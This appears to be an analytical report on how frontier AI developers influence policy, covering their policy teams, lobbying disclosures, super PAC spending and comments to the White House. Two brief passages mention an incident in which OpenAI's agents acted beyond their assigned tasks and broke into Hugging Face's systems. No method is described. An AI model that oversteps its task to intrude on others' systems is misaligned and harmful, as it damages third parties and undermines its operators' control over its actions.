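The older technology companies handle AI within large departments that also deal with competition law, privacy and tax. At Google, Kent Walker has led both global affairs and the legal department. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has its own safety and governance researchers under Allan Dafoe, who founded a research centre on AI governance at Oxford. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, oversees legal and government affairs, while the company's Office of Responsible AI sets internal rules and contributes to an annual public report. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, took over Meta's global affairs from Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister.

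A department that covers so many subjects may adjust its advice on one to help with another. A company defending itself against a competition lawsuit, for instance, might avoid asking for any AI rule that looks like a barrier to newcomers, whatever its researchers think of the rule.

xAI's most visible contact with government has been its founder, Elon Musk, who worked in the Trump administration for several months in 2025 while controlling the company.

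The table lists the main policy units. Entries for Google, Microsoft and Meta describe 2025. "Unclear" means that public announcements and news reports about the OpenAI and Anthropic appointments don't settle the point, or that there was no firm account to draw on.

| Company and unit | Head | Reports to | Research output | Lobbying role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Global Affairs | Chris Lehane | Unclear | Policy proposals and memos | Leads contact with federal, state and foreign governments |
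| OpenAI, Strategic Futures | Dean Ball | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer | Signed essays and papers | Develops proposals for legislation |
| Anthropic, global affairs | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Daniela Amodei, president | Unclear | Manages relations with governments |
| Anthropic, Public Policy | Sarah Heck | Unclear | Policy positions | Argues for the company's priorities |
| Anthropic Institute | Jack Clark | Unclear | Studies of model capabilities, use and economic effects | Unclear |
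| Google, global affairs | Kent Walker | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Policy papers | Leads contact with governments |
| Google DeepMind, safety and governance | Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind's management | Research on dangerous capabilities and governance | Supplies expertise |
| Microsoft, legal and external affairs | Brad Smith | Satya Nadella, chief executive | Policy papers and a report on responsible AI | Leads contact with governments |
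| Meta, global affairs | Joel Kaplan | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Policy papers | Leads contact with governments |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | A safety framework | Musk deals with officials in person |

### Bodies that the companies share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. It develops common safety practices, supports research and helps members exchange information about threats to their models. It presents itself as a technical body rather than a lobby.

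The Forum can keep to that description and still affect the law. Officials drafting a rule on model testing will probably look for an existing standard, and the Forum's reports contain one written by the companies that would have to follow it. The Forum also benefits the public, because rival companies can warn each other about new methods of attack. An official could judge whose interests the recommendations serve by checking how many of them required members to do something they were not already doing.

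Trade associations exist partly to lobby. Microsoft has long belonged to BSA, a software association, and Google and Meta to NetChoice, which has sued several states over laws on online platforms. An association usually argues in its own name for a position that most members can accept, which may be stricter or more lenient than a given member would want. In 2009 Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases that Apple supported.

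Most disagreements never become that public, so an association's letter against a bill is weak evidence of any one member's view. But the letter lets a member benefit from opposition it has not voiced. A company might praise a safety bill on its website while its dues help pay for a campaign against it. A member that disagreed with the association could say so publicly, and an official can ask it to.

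### Movement between government and the companies

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the firms that government regulates. Several of the appointments above are examples, as is that of Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, who was previously chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. The British appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

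People also move from companies into government. Jade Leung left OpenAI's governance team for the British government's AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from OpenAI and Meta part-time reserve officers to advise it on technology. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary at the time, joined OpenAI about two months after he resigned. Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reported that his resignation followed months of tension with the defence secretary.

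Paul Christiano has moved between AI companies and government in both directions. He worked at OpenAI, founded a non-profit research group, the Alignment Research Center, and then advised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI in a governance role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the company and its controlling non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a director of the non-profit but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, so the company is using a former official's expertise for supervision rather than lobbying.

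Such moves have an innocent explanation. Few people understand both frontier models and government, and each side needs them. The usual worry is that officials will treat a possible future employer gently, or that former officials will get a hearing that others could not. A career history alone cannot confirm either. Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law on AI transparency that Anthropic endorsed. In January 2026 he joined the independent trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission, and in August he joined the company itself. Anthropic may simply have hired someone who already agreed with it. Evidence of favouritism would have to come from decisions made in office, ideally compared with decisions by officials who had no such job to go to.

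Policy staff also move between the companies. OpenAI's Asia-Pacific policy head joined in April 2026 after six years at Google and was leaving six months later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*. Schumer and Harvill-Childs came from Amazon and Meta. A legislator who consults several companies may therefore hear from people with similar training and past employers, so their agreement is less informative than it looks.

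Former officials and colleagues can also vouch for people they know. Chip Pickering, a former Republican congressman who now heads the trade association Incompas, and an Obama-era adviser at the Federal Communications Commission both publicly praised Carlson's appointment at Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work*. Their praise may be deserved, but it shows how much a company's credibility in Washington depends on personal trust, which outsiders can't check.

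### Who decides what researchers publish

An in-house study is most useful to an official when the company would have released it whatever the result. OpenAI reviews what its staff publish. Brundage helped to write several versions of the publication rules and considers some limits reasonable, though he came to find them too restrictive for his own work. A company has good reasons to hold back trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model, but the same review could block a finding that is merely embarrassing without outsiders knowing.

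Press reports in December 2020 described a Google procedure that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain sensitive topics. The reports followed the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. At Meta, then called Facebook, internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers became public in 2021 because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed it. Officials therefore may not see the research a company commissions.

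Ball negotiated unusual freedom at OpenAI. According to Hyperdimensional, nobody at the company approves his newsletter, social media posts or forthcoming book in advance, though he may be unable to discuss lawsuits, future products or confidential plans. Kwon welcomed the prospect of disagreement in a statement to Axios (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). But Ball also told his readers that he joined because the company's leaders shared many of his aims, and that he did not expect to differ starkly from them, so OpenAI took little risk in granting him this independence.

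His team's blog carries a notice that posts express their writers' views and not OpenAI's positions. The first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), cited an incident in which AI agents acted beyond their assigned tasks and affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's own agents had carried out that attack, but the story had been public for weeks, so the post reveals little about whether the team could be the first to publish bad news. Permission to express opinions also doesn't imply permission to release the company's test results. Because of the notice, an essay can influence officials without committing OpenAI to anything in it.

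Anthropic has promised that its Institute will report candidly. The promise covers test results and usage data that outsiders lack, so it could be more useful to an official than a promise of freely expressed opinions. Anthropic did not explain in the launch announcement who approves the Institute's publications or on what grounds anyone could block one. Until there is such a rule, or the Institute has a record of releasing findings that damage the company, officials have only Anthropic's promise to rely on.

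Ball reports to Kwon and not to Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying, so Lehane cannot simply order Strategic Futures to change a paper. The position of OpenAI's economists is less clear. A company spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane had pushed for Chatterji's appointment, which shows that he influenced who leads the research but not that he controls its findings. Former staff dispute how independent that research has remained.

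Giving the teams separate managers removes only one source of pressure, because both teams still answer to the same chief executive and depend on the same revenue. A shared manager also does not prove that anyone suppresses research. In 2024 some OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the company opposed, after Kwon told staff that they could. This is better evidence of freedom to speak than any organisation chart, although a company can tolerate a signed letter more easily than the publication of damaging data. A public list of the studies each team has started would help show whether companies also tolerate damaging research, because officials could ask about studies that never appeared.

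## What lobbying and election spending records show

Officials can see some of what a company spends on politics. Federal law requires organisations that lobby to report their spending every quarter. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### Federal lobbying since 2024

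Lobbying reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends, and the latest cover July to September 2026. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. It includes Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips used to train AI models, because Nvidia lobbies on some of the same bills as the developers.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 1.76 | 0.72 | 14.8 | 10.3 | 24.4 | 0.64 |
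| 2025, Jan–Mar | 0.56 | 0.36 | – | – | 8.0 | about 0.9 |
| 2025, Apr–Jun | 0.62 | 0.92 | 3.2 | – | 5.8 | – |
| 2025, Jul–Sep | 0.92 | 1.01 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 2025, Oct–Dec | 0.89 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 2026, Jan–Mar | 1.02 | 1.56 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 2026, Apr–Jun | 1.2 | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 5.99 | 1.25 |
| 2026, Jul–Sep | 1.53 | 2.11 | – | – | 5.9 | 2.15 |

Google's 2024 figure covers its whole parent company, Alphabet. A dash means that the press and watchdog counts used for the table include no separate figure for that quarter. Minkin (2025), in *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms, Its Lobbying Operations*, puts Microsoft's total for the first nine months of 2025 at $7.5 million, which leaves about $5.5 million for the two missing quarters.

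Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest among the developers. It reported $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024, then $150,000, $220,000 and $250,000, according to Legilist, a website that republishes official filings. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026, by which time Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had all set records.

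Meta still spent slightly more than those three companies combined. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's total for the quarter at $5.9 million. But Meta also lobbies on many topics other than AI, which in the second quarter of 2025 included misinformation, radio spectrum and digital trade (Axios, 2025). Companies report a single sum for all their topics, so outsiders cannot tell how much Meta spent on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so nearly all of their lobbying money went toward it.

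Some of the growth followed government action against the companies. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses of its models it would permit. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" with lawmakers that quarter, among other subjects. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to its models going offline and a rush to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company in that position would lobby more regardless of its views on AI safety.

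#### Why published totals differ

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code while the other two use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The tax definition makes Nvidia's figure harder to compare because it includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the general public. But it cannot explain the gap, because the $5.79 million already includes Nvidia's spending under that definition.

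POGO more likely counted both the companies' own reports and the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file on their income from each client. A company's own report should already include what it pays those firms, so adding the two would count that money twice. If so, the three companies' spending rose by roughly 30 per cent over the previous quarter, rather than the 23 per cent POGO calculated.

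Google's totals vary for a different reason. Axios counted $3.57 million in lobbying by Google itself in the second quarter of 2026, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. Issue One probably included other Alphabet businesses that lobby, such as the self-driving car company Waymo. For all of 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg figure of $13.1 million for Alphabet, whereas Raw Story quotes an Issue One report that gives $16.6 million. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and its larger figures suit that cause, but counting the whole group is reasonable as long as readers know that the figures cover more than Google.

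#### Compared with a drug maker and an oil company

OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. Its revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described by Garfinkle (2026), so it spent about $230 on lobbying per million dollars of revenue. In 2023 the drug maker Pfizer spent roughly $14 million on revenue of $58.5 billion, or about $240 per million. ExxonMobil spent roughly $7 million on revenue of about $340 billion, or about $20 per million. The lobbying figures for Pfizer and ExxonMobil are approximate, but only a very large error could close the roughly tenfold gap between ExxonMobil and the other two companies.

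Relative to revenue, OpenAI spends about as much on lobbying as a large drug company, which also depends on government approval and government customers. But this ratio is a poor guide to influence, because the cost of meeting a senator does not rise with a company's revenue. OpenAI's lobbying budget grew by 70 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but its revenue grew much faster, so its lobbying spending per million dollars of revenue halved from about $480. Drug and oil companies also lobby heavily through trade associations, whose budgets are not included in these figures.

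### The issues in the filings

Each filing lists the issues the company lobbied on, but companies do not have to divide their spending among them, so the share spent on safety rules is unknown. The closest substitute is to count the listed issues, which is possible only when a company describes them in detail.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter contains 25 entries, counting any that repeat under different headings only once. Sorting them takes some judgement because some name a bill and others only a subject.

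| Subject | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules, oversight and protection of children | 4 | AI regulations and standards; the GUARD Act, on children's use of chatbots |
| Security, reliability and military use | 5 | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act |
| Chips, export controls and copying of models | 6 | Chip Security Act |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 | Workforce Transparency Act |
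| General defence, intelligence and budget bills | 3 | National Defense Authorization Act |
| Government procurement, energy and health care | 3 | Energy infrastructure for AI |

On a strict count, safety rules account for four of the 25 entries, or 16 per cent. Adding security, reliability and military use raises the share to 36 per cent, and adding export controls raises it to 60 per cent. Anthropic would probably argue that export controls are safety policy too, because it considers powerful AI dangerous in the hands of a hostile government. But chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and readers cannot tell from the filing which reason mattered more.

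The count also weights all entries equally. Anthropic's lobbyists may have mentioned the Workforce Transparency Act once and spent weeks on procurement, which fills only one line.

OpenAI has disclosed much less detail. On the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, it reported $890,000 of lobbying and described the issues in one line as artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright. "Artificial intelligence" could cover lobbying for or against a safety law. Earlier filings by an outside firm working for OpenAI were more specific. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from those filings, including one on managing AI risks in federal agencies and one on deceptive AI content in elections.

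OpenAI described its lobbying more fully in the third quarter of 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge, the company lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, copyright, and antitrust protection for sharing information. The first two are plainly about safety. The antitrust protection might be too, since companies that fear a competition lawsuit may hesitate to warn rivals about an attack. But an overly broad exemption could also protect agreements unrelated to safety, and the filing does not include the wording OpenAI wanted.

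The change came just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI may have concluded from the incident that the law needed stronger safeguards, or it may have wanted a say in rules that had become more likely. The entry would be the same in either case, so it can't be used to determine OpenAI's motive.

The older companies' lists mix AI with the rest of their business. Microsoft's list for the first quarter of 2026 included AI in education, tax, software patents, cloud computing and copyright. Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Meta's list for the second quarter of 2026 included AI transparency, child safety, privacy and energy. Nvidia's list for the third quarter included responsible AI design, 6G networks, quantum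 computing, competition policy and export controls. The share of topics about safety in any of these lists would depend mostly on how many unrelated products the company sells.

A filing also does not record which side the company took. Readers have to check the company's public positions to find out whether it supports a given provision (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobby on export controls, but Anthropic wants strict limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling them.

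The sums spent on lobbying do not show what it achieved. Nvidia spent almost $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, when it was trying to persuade the Trump administration to reverse limits on chip exports that President Biden had introduced in his last days in office. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025) concluded that the effort had achieved little. In April the administration had tightened the rules by requiring a licence for a chip that Nvidia sold in China, but in May it abandoned the Biden rule. Whether the lobbying appears to have worked therefore depends on which month is considered, and neither decision shows what the administration would have done if Nvidia had spent nothing.

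### Work that the federal filings miss

Policy research is probably the largest expense missing from a frontier developer's filings. If each of the Anthropic Institute's 30 or so original staff cost the company $300,000 a year, a modest assumption for the industry, the Institute would cost $9 million a year, little of which is likely to appear in a filing. That is almost three times what Anthropic reported for lobbying in 2025.

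The time threshold can also keep senior people off the list. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 lists seven of its staff as lobbyists, but not Sarah Heck, who leads its Public Policy team, or Jack Clark, who leads the Institute. Both may fall below the Act's 20 per cent threshold, so their absence is not evidence of a breach. But an official might reasonably give more weight to a conversation with the head of the team than to one with a registered member of it.

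Trade associations report their lobbying under their own names. TechNet, whose members include Nvidia, spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier, as local opposition to data centres grew. A company may include part of its membership dues in its own lobbying total, but its filing does not list the associations that received them. An official who gets a letter from an association cannot tell from these records which member paid for it.

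Some outside lobbying firms represent more than one AI company. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, including 31 at private firms that represented at least two of the six. A senator's aide who hears similar arguments on behalf of two companies may be hearing them from the same person.

Many other organisations also lobby on AI. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. Public Citizen flagged every disclosure that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so a lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated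 that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year. That is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent, which suggests their policy teams compete with many other interests for officials' attention.

Federal lobbying totals also leave out most state work. In January 2026, OpenAI filed papers in California as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee set up to support a ballot measure on children's use of AI (OpenAI, 2026). A campaign like this can change the law in the country's most populous state, but spending on it doesn't count toward the company's federal lobbying total.

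### Election money

Since 2025, people who made their money in AI have tried to influence who wins elections, as well as lobbying the officials who win them.

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started in August 2025. Its main backers are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It favours a single, light set of national rules over separate state laws. A rival network, Public First, followed some months later and supports tighter regulation. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit part of the network, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

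*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. The money can still pay for things such as advertisements about AI policy or work on legislation. The restriction is meaningful, but the gift could still increase election spending indirectly, because a group that receives $20 million for its general work can spend more of its other income on candidates.

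Anthropic also has an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law caps each person's contribution at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). If 200 employees each gave the maximum, the PAC would raise $1 million a year, a twentieth of what the company gave Public First Action.

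Meta runs its own super PACs rather than joining either network. Minkin reports that Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Both focus on state elections, whose winners will vote on AI bills that affect the company.

#### Pledged, raised and spent

Estimates of the industry's election money range from about $50 million to almost $200 million, mainly because they measure different things. Minkin's figure of $100 million is the initial investment that Leading the Future's backers announced. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that technology leaders had put more than $190 million into super PACs by April 2026, a total that covers more of the industry. Sledge counted only the $50.7 million that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent on congressional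 primaries.

Sledge's figure is the best guide to what was spent to influence voters, because he took it from FEC records. Super PACs must report large independent expenditures to the commission within days and name the candidate each was meant to help or hurt. A pledge requires no such report, and the donor may pay it late or never. But FEC records omit most spending on state races, including much of Meta's, and they exclude what non-profits spend on issues rather than candidates. Anthropic's $20 million should therefore not be added to the $50.7 million or compared with it as if both were campaign spending.

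The name in an FEC report may also reveal little. A donor can give through a limited liability company, and Delaware, where many American companies are registered, does not publish the owners of such companies. The report then shows a company name and an address. Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, but no one can enforce the rule until someone discovers the arrangement. A committee can also pay a Delaware company that hires other firms to make and place advertisements, and the committee's report need not name those firms.

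California requires more disclosure. OpenAI sponsored the ballot committee through OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company. It had to tell the state that OpenAI Global, LLC held 99 per cent of OpCo, and that the members of OpenAI Global were Microsoft and OAI Corporation. The committee had OpenAI in its name, so its backer was already clear, but the same requirement would be more useful for a little-known donor.

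#### The Bores primary

The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of their total for the primaries, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. Bores, a New York state assembly member, was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety.

Some of the advertising was not about AI. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration service. That was a sensible line of attack in a liberal district, but the group's donors included technology investors with no evident objection to Palantir. Bores's record on AI regulation, the issue the group exists to address, therefore explains their spending better than the content of the advertisements does.

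No one can tell from the primary result how many votes the spending changed, because both networks spent money on the race and voters had other candidates and issues to consider. Attacks by a wealthy industry may also have made Bores better known and given him something to campaign against.

The campaign against Bores may also have been aimed at legislators elsewhere. Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a crypto-funded super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. As Sledge describes the model, a group raises a very large fund, punishes candidates who want regulation, and supports allies in both parties. If it works, a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and no election result or spending report would record that. The publicity could also encourage legislators to pursue regulation, if they found that being attacked by AI companies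 made them more popular.

#### The general election

Sledge also sorted the spending by type of race, using FEC records and independent ratings of how close each race was. Most of the money spent on primaries went to close races, but most of the general election money did not. Only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending in the 2026 elections went to contested general election races. Leading the Future, the largest network, spent modestly in the general election, and mostly in safe seats.

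Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had retreated because the public had turned against AI and data centres. The timing fits, but the groups may also have had less reason to spend once the primaries were over. In a safe seat, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, so a group that wants to change who holds the seat has to spend by then. Money spent afterwards on a near-certain winner can do little to change the result. It can still earn goodwill with someone who will soon vote on AI bills, which fits Hall and Deardorff's observation that donors favour their allies.

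The results of 3 November are a weak test of the industry's power, because a super PAC that backs candidates in safe seats will have a high success rate even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Only close races could offer evidence that AI money changed a result, and the networks put very little into those. Sledge published his count five days before the vote, so it excludes any final burst of spending.

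#### What the donors say

OpenAI has responded to criticism of Leading the Future by saying that the Brockmans gave their own money and the company gave none. This distinction matters because a personal gift does not need the approval of OpenAI's board and is not evidence that OpenAI's policy team supports every candidate the group backs. But Greg Brockman is the company's president, and much of his wealth depends on its value. His gifts would benefit OpenAI if Leading the Future blocked rules that were expensive for the company. An official dealing with OpenAI's lobbyists will also know that one of the company's leaders is paying for campaigns against people who write such rules, even if the lobbyists never mention it.

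Anthropic says it is countering much larger sums from opponents of regulation. The figures support this, since the backers of Leading the Future announced five times as much as Anthropic's $20 million gift. Anthropic's gift also contradicts a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, the head of an AI safety campaign group, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

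Anthropic could still be acting in its own interest even though it was outspent. The gift shows that the company will pay to promote its position, but its motive could be either fear of an accident or hope that regulation will protect it from competitors. An official would learn more by checking which rules Public First Action used the money to support.

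## What the companies' written advice contains

When companies send comments to government agencies, they state what they want, usually with reasons and sometimes with evidence. Agencies publish most of these comments. A federal lobbying report lists the subjects that a company raised but not what it asked for.

### How much evidence businesses cite

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on AI that companies, universities, campaign groups, public bodies and individuals sent to US agencies. The comments came from 40 dockets, the files in which an agency gathers comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept only dockets that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, and dropped mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages.

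They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to pick out every sentence with a link, footnote or reference, along with its source. They checked its results against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand. The model found about nine in ten of the citing sentences, and about four in five of its selections were correct. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and compared the types of commenter after allowing for length.

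In comments of equal length, universities, campaign groups, public bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, compared with nearly ten for a university comment. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. The paper gives this ratio as 8.16 in its chart and 7.84 in its text, a difference well within the chart's margin of error (4.6 to 14.6).

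Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, an official who reads only a company's own comment may miss the best-documented version of its argument.

More than half of the commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of the 779 produced 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 campaign groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Businesses stood out only in citing a higher share of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Preprints made up 64.1 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research papers (75 of 117), compared with 48.6 per cent for campaign groups and 38.5 per cent for universities.

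Tran and colleagues call this result exploratory, and it is weak evidence of anything improper, because preprints are normal in AI research and made up 41.9 per cent of all research citations in the comments. By the paper's own counts, businesses had produced 15.6 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities, which contradicts the statement in its discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

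The study provides little information about frontier developers in particular, because its "business" category covers companies of every kind. Counting citations also doesn't measure accuracy, since a comment can misdescribe every study it cites, or completeness. Tran and colleagues describe campaign groups as honest brokers because they cite many types of source, but a group can do that and still choose only the sources that support its side. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment favoured.

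The categories also put developers at a disadvantage. A company's report on how its model behaved in testing may be the most useful evidence the company has, but the study would usually count the report as a website.

Advice that contains more evidence is not necessarily more influential. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

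### Looking for capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, the revolving door, sponsoring research and exaggerating what a technology can do. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape.

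Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint list. This removed simple mistakes. In one case, a reader had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence firm as economic coercion of a government, and the team dropped the label. But another team might still have reached a different list.

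The results also depended on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but 3 per cent of the second. The combined count is therefore weak evidence of how often companies lobby, and Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

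They also count attempts at influence, which Wei and colleagues define as capture only if they succeed and harm the public. The list of mechanisms is more useful for questioning a company's advice than for proving that officials have been misled.

### What the companies asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House science office invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. The invitation favoured certain answers, since NITRD, the federal office that coordinated it, said the plan was meant to enhance America's AI dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The submissions therefore show what the companies thought this administration might grant, which may be less than they wanted.

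The submissions from OpenAI (Lehane, 2025) and Anthropic (2025) rely heavily on the companies' own material. Lehane links to nine documents. Four are by OpenAI or Sam Altman, and none is a research article. In Anthropic's submission, four of the first six footnotes cite the company or its chief executive. One cites the test report for its newest model, which an official could hardly have got from anyone else.

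The table sorts the main requests by their likely effect on the company. "Serves" means the request would probably raise the company's revenue, cut its costs or hold back a competitor. Requests with this label may or may not also benefit the public. Google's entries are based on its own summary and press reports from the time, and the dash marks a subject on which these sources contain no clear request.

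| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Strict limits on China, but no caps on computing power for most other countries: serves | Tighter limits on chips for China and on small orders elsewhere: serves | Lighter rules for US cloud companies: serves |
| Copyright | Freedom to train models on copyrighted work: serves | No request | Freedom to train models on copyrighted work: serves |
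| Government testing | Voluntary tests, with relief from state laws for companies that take part: serves | Keep the AI Safety Institute, and require tests if there is evidence of critical risks: not clear | – |
| Energy | Faster permits, tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees: serves | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027: serves | Faster permits and more transmission lines: serves |
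| Procurement | Faster security approval for AI products: serves | AI tools wherever federal employees handle text, images, audio or video: serves | Simpler purchasing: serves |

Twelve of the thirteen requests serve the company that made them, and none clearly goes against its interests. One would expect this of an issue advocate, but it does not make the requests bad policy. Faster permits for power lines, for example, might help hospitals and factories as well as data centres.

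Anthropic's request for compulsory testing is the hardest to classify. The tests could delay its products and expose their faults. But Anthropic was already testing its models with the US and British governments, so a legal duty would have burdened it less than it would have burdened a rival that had not started. Anthropic also proposed that the duty apply only if there was evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks.

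OpenAI made one request that would cost it money, though it falls outside the table's five subjects. Lehane proposed requiring AI companies to give "meaningful amounts" of computing power to public universities. He did not specify an amount, so the cost could be trivial or large.

#### What the details reveal

The broad aim of a request can look neutral while the details favour the company. Lehane complained that federal security approval for a cloud product takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world. He suggested a faster route for AI tools and listed criteria a company might have to meet. Several concern security, such as a recent test in which outsiders try to break in. Another is that the company has its own AI model, ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test such as MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects.

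A high score on exam questions does not show that a product will keep government data safe. The criterion was only a suggestion, and an agency might reasonably prefer strong models. But making such a score a condition for faster security approval would give OpenAI a slight regulatory advantage, because OpenAI would qualify and a small company that builds a secure product on someone else's model would not.

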